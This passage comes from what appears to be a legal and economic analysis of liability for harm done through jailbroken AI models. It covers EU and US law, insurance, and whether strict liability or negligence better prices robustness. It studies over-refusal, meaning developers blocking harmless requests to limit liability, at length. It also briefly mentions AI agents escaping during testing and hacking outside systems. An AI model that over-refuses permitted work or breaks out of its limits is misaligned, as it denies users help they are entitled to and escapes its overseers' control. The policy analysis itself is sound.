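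The Cyber Resilience Act, another 2024 regulation, covers hardware and software with digital connections. Since September 2026, manufacturers and importers have had to report to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting (Computable, *Hoe de Cyber Resilience Act de regels verandert voor consumentenelektronica*, 2026). From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to repair vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates.

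This regulation does not fit jailbreaks neatly. It covers software that a company places on the market and any remote processing that software needs, so it may cover a phone app that depends on the developer's servers but not a model available only through a website. Its drafters were also thinking of attackers who break into products. If the regulation does apply, a developer that left a reported jailbreak unfixed for six weeks would struggle to claim that it acted without delay.

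### Why the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in suits over AI. It would have covered any victim and any damage that national law compensates. It was never adopted, which hurts the hospital more than the patient, because the patient can use the product directive.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wrote in its work program for that year that it foresaw no agreement on the text. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a new liability law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives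 Europe a full rulebook. However, the AI Act lets regulators fine a developer but does not make the developer compensate anyone, including the hospital.

The dispute in the European Parliament is partly about harm that occurs before a product is released. Under the product directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never marketed the product or brought it into use. The directive therefore could fail to cover an AI agent that escapes during testing and hacks another company. Jahangir (2026) also discusses this gap with the Italian member Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

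### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, is the American bill closest to the European directive. Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The table lists the provisions most relevant to jailbreaks.

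| Provision | Rule | Effect in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 2 and 3 | AI systems are products | The developer can't argue that its model is a service |
| Section 101(a) | A developer is liable for careless design, and for a product that is unreasonably dangerous under foreseeable use or misuse | The extortionist's crime does not take the case outside the bill |
| Section 101(b) | The plaintiff must prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable | The patient has to name a better safeguard |
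| Section 101(d) | No strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification" | The developer gets a partial defense in variant D |
| Section 102 | A deployer that substantially modifies a product, or intentionally misuses it, is liable like a developer | The patient could sue a company that removed the filters |
| Section 302 | A deployer can be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach | Services built on foreign models carry more risk |

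The wording on foreseeable misuse helps the patient more than the European wording does, because nothing in it suggests that the misuse has to be lawful, and the developer's refusal training shows that the developer foresaw requests for ransomware.

The bill's rules on design are less clear. One claim covers careless design, and a separate claim makes the developer strictly liable for a defective product, however careful the developer was. The requirement to prove an alternative design cites the first claim by number but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", which belongs to the second. A developer would argue that the requirement covers both. If it covers only the first, a plaintiff could win on strict liability without naming a better safeguard, and judges would need another way to decide whether the model was defective.

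The parties in variant A could also dispute which date applies. The patient must show that a better design was available "at the time of sale or distribution". For a closed model, she could argue that the developer distributes the model again each time it lets a customer use it. If a judge used the release date instead, what the developer learned later would not count toward this claim.

The developer could not use the modification defense in variants A to C, because typed requests do not alter the model. In variant D, the patient could rely on the word "solely" to argue that releasing the weights also contributed to her injury. The defense applies only to strict liability, so she could still claim that the release was careless.

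The developer's intent matters a great deal for deployers, because an intended use counts as neither modification nor misuse. If the developer had unconditionally offered all customers the option to turn off the hacking filter, the company that turned it off for every user of its programming assistant could argue that it used the model as intended. If the developer had offered the option only for security work, that defense would probably fail.

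It is unclear whether the hospital could sue. The bill defines a claimant as any person, which includes companies, and the heading of section 101 mentions harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The sponsors probably meant to include businesses, but a court might not read the list to include them.

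The bill would also make terms of use unenforceable if they waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. This would matter to a family like the Raines, but it matters little to the patient, who never accepted any terms. The bill would apply to every suit filed after it became law, including suits over earlier harm. Developers would surely object, since they could not retroactively change safeguards they had chosen under the old rules.

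### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in the fall of 2026. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill followed disclosures that companies' own models had broken into outside systems.

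Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. The patient might be able to prove it in variant A if the developer had read the report of the jailbreak and done nothing for six weeks. She would have little chance in variant B. She might also have to show that an agent carried out the attack, because it is unclear whether a model that only writes a program for a criminal to use is itself hacking.

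At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley said that if a recklessly made product should "crash a hospital ER", its makers should be responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Civil liability avoids much of that problem, since a plaintiff can prove a company was careless without showing that a model had intent.

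Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Such commitments don't give victims a right to sue, but a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of what the companies considered responsible.

### State laws on frontier developers

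California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can collect its penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a victim cannot sue under it.

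The patient would have difficulty using a breach of SB 53 as evidence of negligence because the law is aimed at much larger disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight, but the extortionist directed his attack himself. The developer's published plan may be more useful to her. If the developer promised in it to fix serious jailbreaks within days, a jury could compare that promise with the six weeks in variant A.

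New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act creates no right for victims to sue.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could indirectly help victims who sue, because an audit that found weak safeguards before an attack would be a dated record by someone with no stake in the lawsuit.

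### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has also acted against a jailbreak without an AI liability statute. In June 2026, it used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The immediate reason was a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was.

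The order was an awkward remedy for a jailbreak because its terms left an American criminal free to use the same technique while denying a foreign hospital's security staff a tool for defending their computers. The government did not have to prove that the model was defective, that Anthropic had been careless or that anyone had been hurt.

A plaintiff could try to use such an episode as evidence. European judges must consider a recall or similar safety intervention by an authority or the company, but the intervention does not create a presumption of a defect. An American plaintiff would face the objection that export controls exist to protect national security and do not set a standard of care toward hospital patients.

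### Federal preemption

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The patient's negligence and product liability claims come from state law, so a broad preemption statute could end her case no matter how weak the developer's safeguards were.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to prepare a federal law that would preempt many of them. The order could not displace any state law by itself, because only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can do that.

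Supporters of preemption argue that developers cannot follow fifty sets of rules for one model, and that the burden would help China. People in every state use the same model, so a strict rule in one large state can affect users everywhere. Opponents reply that Congress has not written national safety rules to replace the state ones. The argument about fifty sets of rules is also weaker for negligence than for reporting deadlines, because the basic duty of reasonable care is much the same in every state.

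Whether a preemption statute stopped tort suits would depend on its exact words. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a boating statute preempting any state "law or regulation" on certain safety matters did not bar claims based on judge-made law, so the family of a woman killed by a propeller could sue the engine's maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a medical device statute preempting state "requirements" did bar such claims. A man injured when a catheter burst in his artery lost his case because federal regulators had approved the device.

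The 2025 House ban used the words "law or regulation" and made exceptions for some generally applicable laws, so the patient could probably have kept her negligence claim. A future bill might use "requirements" or name tort suits directly, which could bar her claim. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, overrides only state laws that conflict with it and lets states give victims stronger protection. The patient would be worst off under a statute that preempted her state claims without creating a federal one, because she would be left with only a claim against an extortionist who has no money.

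## How liability rules change spending on robustness

Liability compensates victims and gives developers a reason to pay for safeguards before an attack happens. The strength of that incentive depends on which costs the law makes developers bear and how often they have to pay them.

### What a profit-seeking developer would choose

An example with invented figures for three levels of safeguards can be used to compare the liability rules. Basic safeguards cost the developer $2 million a year and leave $40 million in expected harm, for a total cost to society of $42 million. Better safeguards cost $10 million and leave $15 million in expected harm, for a total of $25 million, the lowest of the three. The strongest safeguards cost $12 million and leave $8 million in expected harm, but their refusals also cost users $18 million, which brings the total to $38 million.

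A developer that cares only about profit picks the level that costs it least. The table shows each level's annual cost to the developer in millions of dollars, assuming that it loses no customers because of refusals. The negligence columns apply if courts require the better level and make a developer below it pay for all the harm done by users who jailbreak its model.

| Level | No liability | Strict liability | Strict liability, 30% of harm paid for | Negligence | Negligence, 30% of harm paid for |
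|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 42 | 14.0 | 42 | 14.0 |
| Better | 10 | 25 | 14.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Strongest | 12 | 20 | 14.4 | 12 | 12 |
| Developer's choice | Basic | Strongest | Basic | Better | Better |

With no liability, the developer saves $8 million by staying with basic rather than better robustness, but third parties suffer $25 million more harm.

Strict liability instead leads the developer to choose too much robustness. Moving from better to strongest safeguards costs the developer $2 million and saves it $7 million in damages, so it makes the move, even though its users lose $18 million. The result is over-refusal, in which the model turns down useful requests because the developer pays for harm from the model's answers but not for users' losses from its refusals.

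The developer would often not pay for all the harm, because some victims never learn that a model helped their attacker, some cannot prove that the attacker needed its help, and some have lost only revenue, which courts may not compensate. With these figures, a developer under strict liability chooses the basic level if it pays for less than about 31% of the harm and the strongest if it pays for more, so it never chooses the better level. A legislature that raised damages to make up for missing claims would therefore move the developer from providing too little protection to refusing too many requests.

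Slow courts reduce the incentive to spend on robustness, just as missing claims do. Suppose the developer eventually pays for 60% of the harm, but five years after the attack. A company that discounts future costs by 15% a year values each of those dollars at about 50 cents today. If awards carry no interest, it would behave as if it paid for only 30% of the harm.

The negligence rule does better in the table because a developer at the better level owes nothing for the remaining $15 million of harm. Careful developers therefore have no reason to add refusals, and careless ones risk a large bill. But the last column depends on a careless developer paying for all the harm. Under the but-for test, it should pay only for the $25 million that reasonable care would have prevented. If it pays for 30% of that, the basic level costs it $9.5 million in total, slightly less than the $10 million cost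 of the better level.

The court also has to choose the right standard. If it requires only basic safeguards, the developer will stop there. If jurors overlook what users lose and require the strongest level, the developer will adopt it for $12 million, and negligence will cause the same over-refusal as strict liability. Uncertainty about the standard can also lead to over-refusal. A developer at the better level saves money by moving to the strongest level if it thinks a jury is more than about 13% likely to wrongly find it negligent, provided the strongest level would protect it from that mistake.

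### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil is a leading advocate of strict liability for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares advanced AI development with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger, whose owner pays for a neighbor's injuries no matter how carefully he guarded the animal. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he argues that current law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and courts can rarely award punitive damages. He wants courts or legislatures to change both rules, and legislatures to require developers to carry insurance. Dean Ball, a policy writer who prefers a different system, writes in *How Should AI Liability Work?* that advocates hope for a "race to the top" in safety, and grants that they have a point.

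The table leaves out one of Weil's arguments, about how much of a risky activity a company carries on, because it holds the number of users fixed. Suppose one more anonymous account would bring the developer $20 in profit and expose strangers to $30 in expected harm, even with reasonable safeguards. The developer would turn the customer away under strict liability, but under negligence it would open the account because it would owe nothing for the harm.

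Weil also argues that developers cannot be negligent for failures that current science cannot prevent, because they had no precaution to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. This answer works well for a model that nobody should have released, but it is weaker for the anonymous account, since few juries would call it careless to accept one more customer.

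Over-refusal is the main difficulty for Weil, who would offset it with grants, tax credits or prizes for AI development that benefits the public. The table supports Ramakrishnan's objection that a general subsidy would not help. A $20 million grant reduces the developer's costs equally at all three levels, so the "strongest" level is still the cheapest. A payment for answering the requests that the strongest filters would block could work, and if it exceeded $5 million a year, the developer would switch back to the "better" level. But the government would have to know which of those requests were useful, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will soon create such a scheme.

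The risk of losing customers may discourage excessive refusals even without a subsidy. Users who get too many refusals switch to a competitor, so a developer loses some revenue when its users lose value. If it lost more than about 28 cents for each dollar its users lost, strict liability would lead it to the better level. Developers respond to such losses to some degree, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter. Much of the argument over strict liability depends on the size of this loss, but nobody seems to have measured whether it is closer to 5 cents or 50.

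### When the user cannot pay

Another argument for strict liability is that the person who did the harm may be unable to pay for it, as with the extortionist in the hospital case. On this view, that person should pay first, and the seller should pay whatever he cannot. Otherwise someone with $500 could do $50 million of damage, and nobody able to pay for it would have a reason to stop him. The seller would in effect insure the public against its own customers and add the cost to its prices. The user could not buy that insurance himself, because liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder intended.

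Because extortionists can rarely pay, this proposal would work much like strict liability and give the same results in the table. It has the advantage of encouraging precautions other than refusal. A developer that had to pay for its customers' crimes might charge more for anonymous access, or ask for identification before letting anyone use the model for hacking.

Critics reply that malice is much harder to design against than error. A saw guard keeps protecting careless workers, but a criminal blocked by a filter will look for a way around it. Victims can also sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware no matter which model wrote it, but it has less reason to pay for backups if the developer covers its losses.

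The critics' most serious objection to strict liability is that a seller collects only part of what its product is worth to users. Suppose the developer in the table earns $15 million a year from a model that its users value at $100 million. Strict liability would cost the developer at least $20 million, so it would withdraw the model, even though the benefits far exceed the harm at any of the three levels. Under negligence, it would spend $10 million and keep selling. Models that companies give away would be the most likely to be withdrawn under strict liability, since they bring in little or no revenue to cover the damages.

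### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever a user used the answer for self-harm, it would make the model "clam up far more often than is desirable". If it had to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interests would match society's. He adds that strict liability could distort which markets a developer enters. A chatbot for the public will reach more people with mental illness than an equally profitable service for businesses, so the developer might choose to serve businesses instead.

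Some advocates would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous. A model that finds flaws in complicated software is less dangerous, and one that finds flaws in simple software is less dangerous still. These abilities differ in how much risk they create, and courts already weigh risk against benefit under negligence law.

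The table suggests that a narrow rule would be easier to defend for ransomware, which few honest users need. If refusals at the strongest level cost honest users $1 million instead of $18 million, that level would cost society $21 million in total and be the best choice. Strict liability would then lead the developer to choose it, at least if the developer paid for most of the harm. Over-refusal is a much bigger problem for subjects such as medicine or searching for vulnerabilities, where honest and dishonest users ask for similar things.

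Ramakrishnan concedes that a negligence rule can also suppress useful answers, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes. He proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early. That would reduce the chance of a mistaken verdict against a careful developer, but a judge who dismisses a case before the developer hands over its records may also reject a claim from a victim who needed those records to prove carelessness.

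### Making only applications liable

Andrew Ng's proposal would exempt underlying models from liability but not applications, so a developer could still be liable for a chatbot it sells. The exemption would matter when a deployer builds on the model or someone downloads the weights.

A developer with no liability would choose the basic option unless its customers paid it to do more, and deployers that bore the cost of accidents would have a reason to pay. Tsoy (2026) models this situation in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One company provides a model to several competing firms, and only those firms bear the cost when the model misbehaves. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers.

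In this model, accident costs fall as the amount of safety training data *n* rises, following the formula *b* / *n*^β. Here *b* measures how costly accidents are to the firm, and β measures how quickly additional data makes them rarer. When the firms do some safety training themselves, the total amount of safety data they end up with is

*k* = (β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

*A* is how strongly a firm's profits depend on its costs, and λ is the price of data. Higher fines for accidents raise *b*. If β is 1, doubling *b* increases the amount of safety data by about 41%, so spending on it rises with liability, but less than proportionally.

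The developer also gains from a safer model because it can charge more for access. But it captures only part of what deployers save, so it may invest too little. In the table's invented figures, moving from basic to better robustness would cost the developer $8 million and save deployers $25 million if they paid for all the harm. The developer would do it only if it could collect at least 32% of that saving in higher fees.

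Tsoy reports that the results are similar if the provider is also liable, which makes sense when the two companies can adjust their prices to reflect who pays. Tsoy's model has limits as a guide to jailbreaks because it covers lower-impact errors, such as bad advice, and excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that safety spending never makes the AI model less useful, so it cannot be used to test whether liability causes over-refusal.

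*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes more generally, from the economics of accident law, that when several parties can each reduce harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to underinvest in prevention. This counts against Ng's rule, since a developer can improve refusal training for every deployer at once. Ng's rule fits better when a deployer has created the danger itself, for instance by turning off a filter that worked.

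### Harm larger than the developer's assets

A company cannot pay out more than it has. Ramakrishnan illustrates the consequence with a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without precautions the risk is 2%. The developer can choose among three safety programs, and working through his figures gives these totals in millions of dollars:

| Program | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost to society, including expected harm | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
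|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society needs the comprehensive program, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. A catastrophe can cost the developer at most the $5 billion it owns, so a 1% risk of one is an expected loss of $50 million. Paying $40 million more for the advanced program would reduce that expected loss by only $25 million.

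A negligence rule improves on this because a careful developer could survive the catastrophe. If courts required the advanced program, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing afterward, while the basic program would cost it $60 million. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its executives that good safety practice protects the company from ruin.

By his figures, a negligence rule would also do little here. Even if courts required the comprehensive program, a purely self-interested developer would still choose the basic one, because it would cost the developer $60 million rather than $200 million. With no precautions at all, the developer's expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so the threat of damages cannot justify spending more than that, whichever rule applies. To get more spending, a government would have to require the precautions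 in advance or threaten non-financial penalties.

In a commentary published by LawAI, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Ordinary damages cannot make a developer pay for a harm too large to compensate, so he argues that courts should add punitive damages when a related but smaller harm occurs. Suppose a weakness in a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million a year. If the same weakness has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller incident, punitive damages of $1 billion for that incident would also cost the developer $100 million a year on average.

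A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and experts would disagree enormously about it. Current law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require something worse than negligence, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court wrote that few awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the smaller incident did $20 million of harm, Weil's $1 billion would be fifty times that amount.

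In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small incidents without doing much about the large risk. He would therefore base punitive damages on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. In the hospital case, blocking one publicly posted jailbreak would stop novices like the extortionist but would hardly slow an expert team. Under this approach, punitive damages for failing to block it should be small.

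### What insurers will cover

Insurance can help with both insolvency and prevention. An insurer pays victims whom the developer could not pay alone, and it can charge lower premiums to developers with stronger safeguards. But if an insurer covered all of the developer's damages and charged every customer the same premium, the developer in the table would go back to the basic option, even under strict liability.

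Weil wants insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In 2026 insurers were moving in the other direction. For years ordinary business policies had covered AI losses because they did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that the broadest one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" such systems from general liability policies. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create text, images or code.

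Insurers worry that one mistake in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and they have few past losses to base prices on. They faced a similar problem about twenty years ago, when they found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses that nobody had priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

It is unclear how many policies now contain the AI exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that actual use might not be known until customers renewed. By November, the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the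 insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

In the hospital case, for example, a developer whose general liability policy had the broadest exclusion would probably have no cover under it for the patient's claim. The developer might turn to a technology errors and omissions policy, which covers faulty technical work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists this type of policy among those that might cover claims against AI developers. But these policies often exclude bodily injury, so the developer could have no cover for the patient's claim under either policy. The hospital could also be left without cover. If the patient sued it over the delay in her treatment and its own policy had an AI exclusion, its insurer might argue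 that her injury arose out of generative AI because a model wrote the ransomware, even if the hospital had never used generative AI itself.

Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims over AI tools that perform badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began insuring AI agents that pass an audit against its own safety standard. These products are aimed more at businesses that build or use AI tools than at the developers of the largest models. Few businesses have bought them. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have no AI-specific policy. Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, thinks insurers are removing AI coverage from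 policies faster than they are adding it.

Insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks at any price. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that, before selling shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig adds in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that no single insurer may have enough capacity. A law requiring full insurance against such incidents could therefore amount to a ban.

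Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant buys private insurance, all the plants share losses above that amount, and the law caps the total, now at roughly $16 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favors a similar approach for AI, with strict, capped liability placed on the developer alone, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. An attack on one hospital would probably not qualify. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants the government to help build an AI insurance market, because he thinks insurance would speed up AI adoption.

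Insurance also complicates the case for strict liability in ordinary accidents. Many victims already have health or disability insurance, so damages partly duplicate what they would receive anyway, and everyone pays for the duplication. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if the added cost of insurance exceeds the gain in safety. This argument is most convincing when the victims are also the customers who pay the higher prices. The patient in the hospital case may not be a customer, in which case she gets the protection while the developer's users pay for most of it.

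### Evidence from other industries

Software should be the closest comparison, but vendors have so rarely paid damages that researchers have had to rely on mathematical models. In 2011 the economists Terrence August and Tunay Tunca compared three policies: making vendors pay for damage from attacks, making them pay customers' costs of installing patches, and setting security standards. They found that liability for damage did not improve welfare in the short run, when the vendor cannot yet make its program more secure. Making vendors pay for patching could help, depending on how much patches cost to install and how often attackers struck before a patch existed. That same year, Byung Cho Kim, Pei-yu Chen and Tridas Mukhopadhyay modeled how a monopoly vendor decides how secure to make a program when it can release patches later.

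Both models concern losses to the vendor's own customers, who can install patches or refuse to buy. The patient can do neither, so the models probably understate what liability could add in a jailbreak case. The short-run result carries over in part, because a developer cannot build a better filter immediately after a court rules against it. Until it has one, refusing more requests is the quickest way to reduce its exposure.

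Vaccines are the standard example of liability driving useful products off the market. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, and by 1984 two of the three American manufacturers had stopped selling it, at least for a time. The price rose from well under a dollar a dose to more than $10 by 1986, and the economist Richard Manning later attributed most of the increase to litigation. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund and restricted lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites research attributing the vaccine market's revival to this protection. But vaccine makers earned little from a product that protected whole communities, and regulators had already tested it. AI developers earn much more, and most face no comparable approval process, so the vaccine case is better evidence that liability can drive products off the market than evidence about the right level of safeguards.

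An AI developer that over-refuses, blocking harmless questions to look careful, would be acting much like a doctor who orders unhelpful care to guard against lawsuits. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospital spending on elderly Americans with serious heart disease fell by 5% to 9% in states that had limited malpractice liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering some care that protected them without helping patients.

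Liability can also encourage companies to develop safer products. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that manufacturers did more research when their liability costs were moderate and less when those costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that companies patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability, possibly because doctors had less reason to buy devices that reduced their risk of being sued.

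Galasso and Luo's later work gives Ng some support. In the early 1990s, large chemical companies faced lawsuits because medical implants contained their plastics. Patenting of new implants then fell considerably, but patenting of the plastics did not. The suppliers earned little from implants and could lose a great deal, so many stopped selling to implant makers. An AI developer might similarly stop serving hospitals or security firms if it were liable for everything they built. The comparison is limited because an AI developer can do much more to stop jailbreaks than a plastics supplier can do to prevent a surgeon's mistake.

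Whether liability improves safety seems to depend on who controls the danger. Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. But Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose in the early twentieth century after states made employers pay more often. Miners worked largely unsupervised, and better compensation may have led them to take more risks. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that small aircraft became less likely to have accidents after a 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for older planes, which suggests that owners and pilots took more care.

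By that reasoning, liability should have the most effect on closed models, which stay under the developer's control, and less on open-weight models after release. But neither case is quite like the mines or the aircraft, because the miners and pilots risked their own lives, while the extortionist risked someone else's.

### Evidence on AI developers

There is almost no direct evidence on whether liability makes AI developers spend more on robustness. No court has yet ordered the developer of a general-purpose model to compensate someone harmed through a jailbreak, and developers publish little about what they spend on safeguards.

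Cases involving young users offer the strongest hints that lawsuits lead developers to add safeguards. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week of the Raine family's lawsuit in August 2025, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations that November, after several families had sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but both companies were also under pressure from journalists and regulators. Anthropic's fastest known repair of a jailbreak, the new filter for Fable 5, followed an export control order rather than a lawsuit.

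Comparisons between companies also do not separate the effect of liability from other influences on robustness spending. Some developers' models take far longer to jailbreak than others'. American developers face much the same tort law, so other factors, such as their priorities or customers, probably explain most of that gap. Stricter liability might still have an effect, because developers whose models are easiest to jailbreak might improve them if they expected to pay damages.

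There is equally little evidence of over-refusal. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude warn against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", so at least one developer regards the problem as real. But it is impossible to tell from a high refusal rate alone whether lawyers, engineers or public relations staff asked for it.

Europe's new product liability rules may allow a better test. Researchers could send the same set of harmless and dangerous requests to the same models from Europe and the United States, before and after countries adopt the rules, and see whether refusals diverge. But if developers use the same filters everywhere, the answers in both places will change together, and researchers will learn nothing about liability from the comparison.

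## Testing, disclosure and legal protection for researchers

In variant A of the hospital case, the patient's best evidence is that the developer had known of the jailbreak for six weeks. She would have much less evidence if the developer had never looked for jailbreaks and had ignored messages from people who found them. The tests and reports that help a developer repair its safeguards also create dated records of what it knew.

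### Why liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan points out that records of a company's tests can help a plaintiff prove causation. They can also show that the company was aware of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. A diligent company can present its tests as proof of care, but the plaintiff's lawyers can read them too. Companies sometimes respond by being careful about what they write. In 2014, US regulators released a General Motors presentation that advised employees not to use words such as "defect" in their reports.

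Suppose a jailbreak will cause $10 million of harm if it stays open. The developer could find it by spending $1 million on testing, and fix it for another $8 million, including the value users lose through extra refusals. A plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning if the developer never tested for the jailbreak, and a 90% chance if the developer found it and left it open. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

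| Developer's choice | Testing and repair | Expected damages | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Looks, leaves it open | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Looks and repairs it | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Society does best if the developer looks and repairs the jailbreak, but the developer saves $7 million by not looking.

Negligence law limits this strategy, because a company is also responsible for what it should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. If a court applied this rule strictly, the 20% in the table would be higher. But the patient would have to prove what proper testing would have found, which is much harder than producing an email describing the jailbreak.

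Strict liability would make the developer's knowledge less important, since the patient could win without proving it. Ramakrishnan considers this at most a partial solution. Evidence of bad behavior would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Developers would also have more reason to avoid gathering evidence that their models cause harm, because that evidence would matter more to the outcome of the case.

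### Penalties, required testing and protected results

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could require a developer that loses a suit to pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. Legislatures could also make directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had hired no such experts.

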